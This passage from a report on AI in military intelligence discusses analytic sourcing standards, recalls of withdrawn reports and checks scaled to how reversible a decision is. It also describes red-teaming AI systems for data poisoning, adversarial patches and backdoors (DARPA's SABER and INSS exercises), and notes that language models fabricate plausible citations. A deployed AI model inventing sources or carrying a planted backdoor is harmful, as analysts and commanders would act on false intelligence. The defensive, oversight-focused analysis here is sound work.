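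The best credibility grade, 1, requires confirmation from independent sources. Circular reporting can therefore produce a false 1 unless someone traces the confirming reports to their origins.

### What the American directives require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets nine standards for their written analysis. The director approved a further revision in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. The directive's text doesn't mention AI, even in an amendment made after January 2022 that requires yearly training for analysts.

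Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including each source's age, access and motives and the possibility of deliberate deception. They must also separate information from assumptions and judgements. In the invented example of the valve maker, "the manifest names this firm" is information, while "the valves are for a weapons programme" is a judgement. An AI summary that doesn't distinguish between the two fails this standard, even if both statements are true.

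The directive also defines words for probability. "Roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 percent, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. The chain described earlier had three steps with probabilities of 90, 80 and 70 percent. An analyst who multiplies them gets about 50 percent and should write "roughly even chance". A program that reports only the last step would write "likely". Software can check that a report uses the approved words, but someone still has to check the calculation.

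Confidence differs from likelihood because it concerns the strength of the evidence. Analysts are not allowed to combine a confidence level and a probability in one sentence. But the directive did not define the confidence levels, and agencies have applied them inconsistently, according to the National Intelligence University. A model trained on old reports could therefore learn several meanings of "high confidence" with no sign of which one applies.

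Two other standards would help against planted data. Analysts must consider plausible alternative explanations and must say when a major judgement differs from one published earlier. An analyst could ask a chatbot for alternatives, but would do better to write some down first, because reading the chatbot's answer might limit what the analyst thinks of.

A language model can appear to meet all these standards while making a false claim, because it can add neat source descriptions, suitable caveats and two alternatives. A reviewer who reads only the finished text may find nothing wrong, so reviewers also have to open the sources.

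### Tracing a claim to its origin

The 2015 version of ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* gives reviewers some of what they need. Analysts must number their sources, identify each one well enough for readers to find it, and cite the most original source that is suitable for analysis. The directive also strongly encourages them to summarise which sources corroborate or contradict one another.

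To trace the sources of an AI-written assessment, an analyst starts with the passages the model retrieved. The analyst checks that each cited passage exists and supports the sentence that cites it, then follows the passage's sources back to the original person, sensor or document. If the original source is a Telegram post, the analyst has to ask how its author could have known what it claims.

Sometimes a claim has no source passage to check because the model produced it from what it learned in training. Asking the model for its source may not help, since it can invent a plausible citation. An analyst can still use such a claim as a lead for research, but it adds no evidence to a report.

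The directive also covers sources that may disappear. If analysts cite something their agency doesn't routinely store, such as a chat transcript, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. The rule predates modern chatbots, but its wording would cover a chatbot conversation that an analyst cites. An analyst who uses a chatbot without citing it could leave no such record.

The directive also applies only to types of product on a central list, and an agency can request exemptions. In a crisis, an agency can issue a product without full sourcing and reissue it with the sources up to 30 days later. A 30-day wait would have been far too long for the report on the Chinese ship.

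### Recalling what a withdrawn report has touched

Neither directive sets out a procedure for recalling reports. The source identifiers would make one easier to build, because software can use them to find every product that cites a withdrawn report, directly or through other products.

Missing links quickly reduce what such a search finds. Suppose that three products cite the withdrawn report, three more cite each of those, and another three cite each of these nine. That makes 39 affected products. If staff recorded each citation with a probability of 90 percent, and a missing link hides everything beyond it, the expected number found is

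3 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.9² + 27 × 0.9³ ≈ 30

About nine products would stay in circulation. Copies for allies or the public are a particular problem, because the sourcing directive lets agencies remove some or all source details from them.

After finding a product, an analyst has to decide whether its conclusion still holds. In the fuel depot example, three independent reports raised the probability that the depot had closed from 1 percent to about 56 percent. If one report turns out to be forged and has no value as evidence, the analyst removes its likelihood ratio of 5. The odds fall from 125:99 to 25:99, which is a probability of about 20 percent. The product needs rewriting, but the other two reports still make closure much more likely than the initial 1 percent.

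In an AI system, a recall also has to cover the search index, stored summaries and any training set that contains the report. Deleting every copy would be a mistake, because an analyst who later finds the same claim elsewhere needs to know that it was withdrawn. The fabricator notice before the Iraq war failed partly because nobody attached it to the report. A better system would archive the report with the notice on its first page and block the software from retrieving the report as evidence.

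### SABER and operational testing

Armed forces can also look for weaknesses before an enemy exploits them. One way is to use a red team, a group authorised to imitate an adversary and attack its own side's systems. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is trying to build an AI red team that can serve as a model, through a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness.

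DARPA's SABER programme includes a red team meant to assess autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years. According to the programme's page, the team is needed because the risks to military systems in the field "remain largely unknown". Researchers have tested poisoning, adversarial patches and similar attacks mostly under controlled conditions, and nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings.

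DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme of repeated exercises. The first four months are for planning, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. The organisers planned to spend the next nine months on four exercises with unmanned ground vehicles, starting with baseline measurements for attackers and defenders. They would then repeat this stage with drones and use the remaining time to write up tactics and procedures.

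Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages the programme, told SIGNAL Media that testers have concentrated too much on the model. An attacker could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data pipeline or the communication links. Testing these too would cover decoys and spoofed signals.

As of January 2026, the programme page listed no results. Proposals were due in May 2025, so a 24-month programme could not finish before May 2027.

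SABER will also leave much of the analysis pipeline untested. Its exercises focus on discriminative AI, meaning models that recognise or classify things, and exclude language models, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Bastian says industry is already red-teaming language models. But a company testing its chatbot doesn't normally have the military's secret files or its reporting procedures, and the error about the Chinese ship passed through both.

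### Exercises with corrupted outputs

INSS, which published Hershkovitz's primer on data poisoning, wants red teams to test people too. It proposes exercises that give analysts and decision-makers plausible but unreliable AI outputs, and says researchers still have to develop suitable wargaming environments. The NATO experiment with a fabricated video was similar, but it used a fake input rather than corrupted AI output.

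An exercise of this kind could give two groups of analysts the same case file and the same assistant. For one group, the organisers would alter some of the assistant's answers, for example by dropping a "reportedly" or adding a planted source. They would record how many errors each analyst caught, how long this took, and how many sound answers the analyst rejected. The last figure matters because an analyst who rejected everything would catch every error but also lose every sound answer. The West Point experiment measured both missed errors and wrongly rejected answers, but in a much simpler task.

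A good score on a small exercise proves little. A team that catches 86 percent of errors on average, and so misses about one in seven, has about a 5 percent chance of catching all 20 errors planted in an exercise (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect score therefore does not rule out that miss rate.

Participants will also be more alert in an exercise than in their daily work. Organisers could insert false outputs into that work without warning, but one might end up in a real report. To prevent this, they would need to give each planted item a mark that the release software can read but analysts can't see, and block any product that uses the item.

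### Where the main proposals part

In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) argues for more evidence from people on the scene. He expects AI agents to flood the internet with convincing fakes and thinks the US military needs its own agents to filter them. But he also wants soldiers in the field to write structured analysis for systems such as Maven, and scholars to deploy alongside them. He complains that the military has used its soldiers as sensors to collect data points and has seldom asked them to interpret what they see.

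People on the scene can often answer questions that a satellite can't, such as why a village supports a militia. But Krohley goes too far when he calls human observation "the only reliable way to cut through the noise". Radar satellites could find large ships near Hormuz whatever their beacons broadcast, and Curveball, a human source, lied. Krohley's observers would be somewhat different from Curveball because they would be the military's own people, but an enemy can still stage scenes for them, and they can't observe places they can't reach. Their reports will also lose detail if the software has no field for recording doubt.

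In Breaking Defense, Mark Ginsberg calls for provenance standards and for red teams to test whether adversarial training data has already influenced a model, which he says current exercises don't do. A tester could ask about known propaganda stories in several languages, or use DFRLab's method of giving a model the opening of a suspect article. Such tests can find known narratives but are unlikely to find a backdoor or a false claim that nobody has yet noticed.

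Ginsberg adds that distortion doesn't come only from enemies. Israel limits reporting from Gaza, Gulf states control coverage of Iranian strikes on their territory, and the American government has pressed satellite companies to publish less. A provenance check that removed only Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda would not fill these gaps.

INSS also recommends provenance controls but doubts that any single defence can reliably prevent poisoning. It advises commanders and agencies to assume that some poisoning will occur and to plan to work under uncertainty. In practice, a headquarters might keep an earlier version of a model, rehearse the manual method, and decide in advance who can order staff to stop using the software. The advice is incomplete, because INSS itself considers how to manage analysts' confidence in degraded AI an open research problem.

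The sharpest disagreement is about models that nobody can fully inspect. Ginsberg writes that if the military can't verify a model's training data, it should not trust the output "where accuracy matters". Applied strictly, this would rule out most commercial chatbots for intelligence work, since their makers don't publish complete lists of training data. Under the INSS approach, an analyst could use such a chatbot to find leads, provided that other evidence supported the conclusion.

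The INSS advice is more practical for large language models because their training sets are so large. Ginsberg's standard is more realistic for an image classifier that an armed force trains on its own pictures. Krohley's proposal would help most where the web and sensors both provide little information, but observers take years to train, and a force can't send them everywhere after a war has started.

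### The rules in late 2026

The ODNI standards cover intelligence analysis whether or not the analyst uses AI. CNN's anonymous sources said agencies had no shared standard for verifying the output of AI tools. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* reports that one of these sources told Lillis and Cohen there was "no real guidance" on how keeping a human involved in targeting would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

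Official policy favoured speed. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate legacy bureaucratic blockers", according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. The Indian Express reported that, according to some intelligence officials, the spread of AI was pressing analysts to produce and share reports faster. Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. After the ship story appeared, a defence official told The Daily Beast that the department remained committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs", but announced no new procedure.

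IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported on 22 September that three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had written to Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The senators asked that inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, have unrestricted access to investigate the ship report and the Minab strike. They also criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's 2024 policy on AI in national security, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

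The senators wrote that strong standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can guarantee that, just as none has kept human errors out of intelligence reports. A rule requiring analysts to disclose their use of AI and open every cited source would be easier to enforce.

In late October, the senior minority-party members of two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on subjects that included the retention of AI-related documents, contracts with AI companies and cybersecurity (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). Retention matters because without the analyst's prompts and the chatbot's answers, investigators could not establish whether the chatbot misread the evidence about the ship or the analyst misunderstood the chatbot's answers.

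Neither request led to a rule change. Press accounts of the ship report mention no new standard for AI-assisted analysis, although the Pentagon could have issued one without publishing it. The known change after Minab was to the Maven software, to which Palantir added new checks.

### Matching the check to the decision

Every check uses time that the military bought the software to save. At Maven's claimed rate of 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, reviewing each for half an hour would require 500 analysts working at all times, which is more than any headquarters is likely to have.

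The workload is much smaller if analysts review only the targets that commanders intend to strike. American forces hit about 340 targets a day during the 38-day campaign against Iran. If each review took half an hour, a figure invented for illustration, those targets would require 170 hours of review a day, or about 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The first day, with more than 1,000 targets, would have required at least 63 analysts. Trained targeting staff are scarce, but the number needed is no longer absurdly large.

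Analysts can also do much of this work before a war, when they have more time than on the first night of a campaign. Satellite images had shown the school in Minab as separate from the base for about a decade before the strike. A database could block any site from the target list if it had not been verified within a fixed period, until someone verified it again.

A simple calculation shows when a check is worth its delay:

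p · d · L > c

Here p is the probability that the assessment is false, and d is the probability that the check would reveal this. L is the loss from acting on the false assessment, minus whatever the force could later repair, and c is the harm from waiting. Suppose that p is 2 percent, d is 80 percent, and an hour's delay does 1 unit of harm. If the assessment would only send a drone to look at a warehouse, L might be 10. The expected benefit of an hour's check is then 0.16 units, so the drone should go without it. If the assessment would lead troops to board a nuclear-armed state's ship, L might be 10,000. The expected benefit is then 160 units, so the check is clearly worth the delay.

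The chance d that a checker finds an error depends on which sources the checker uses. It may be close to zero if the checker asks a second chatbot that reads the same documents, or reopens the target database to check a target that came from it. A fresh image or an original intercept gives the checker a real chance of finding the error.

A headquarters could turn this into fixed rules, so that tired staff don't have to estimate probabilities at night. The rules might look like this:

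| Action | Can the force reverse it? | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|
| File a report | Yes | Software confirms that the cited sources exist; staff read a random sample |
| Send a drone to look | Mostly | An analyst opens the main source |
| Add a site to a shared target database | Only if all copies stay linked | An analyst traces the claim to its origin and records the source identifiers |
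| Board a foreign ship | Hardly | A second analyst judges the evidence without seeing the AI's answer |
| Strike a building | No | Staff obtain a recent image of the site and check each source behind the target |

ODNI's analytic standards allow some of this flexibility, since agencies may apply them in a way that suits a product's purpose and deadline. But agencies could use a short deadline to justify a light check on a grave decision. An incoming missile may leave only minutes to respond, too little time to trace a document. Commanders can decide in advance which sensor readings must match before they respond. A suspicious cargo ship usually allows more time. A navy can follow it, call it by radio or ask its government about the cargo, all of which are easier to reverse than a boarding.

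An attacker who learns the rules will try to exploit them. A false report that an arms shipment will reach port within the hour creates pressure to skip the check. A series of small steps can also get around graded checks. A doubtful web page may be enough to justify a drone flight, the flight may put a building on a watch list, and the watch list may feed the target database. Each step seems minor to the person who approves it. Before a strike, someone therefore has to check the original web page, because the earlier approvals were only for a drone flight and a place on a list.
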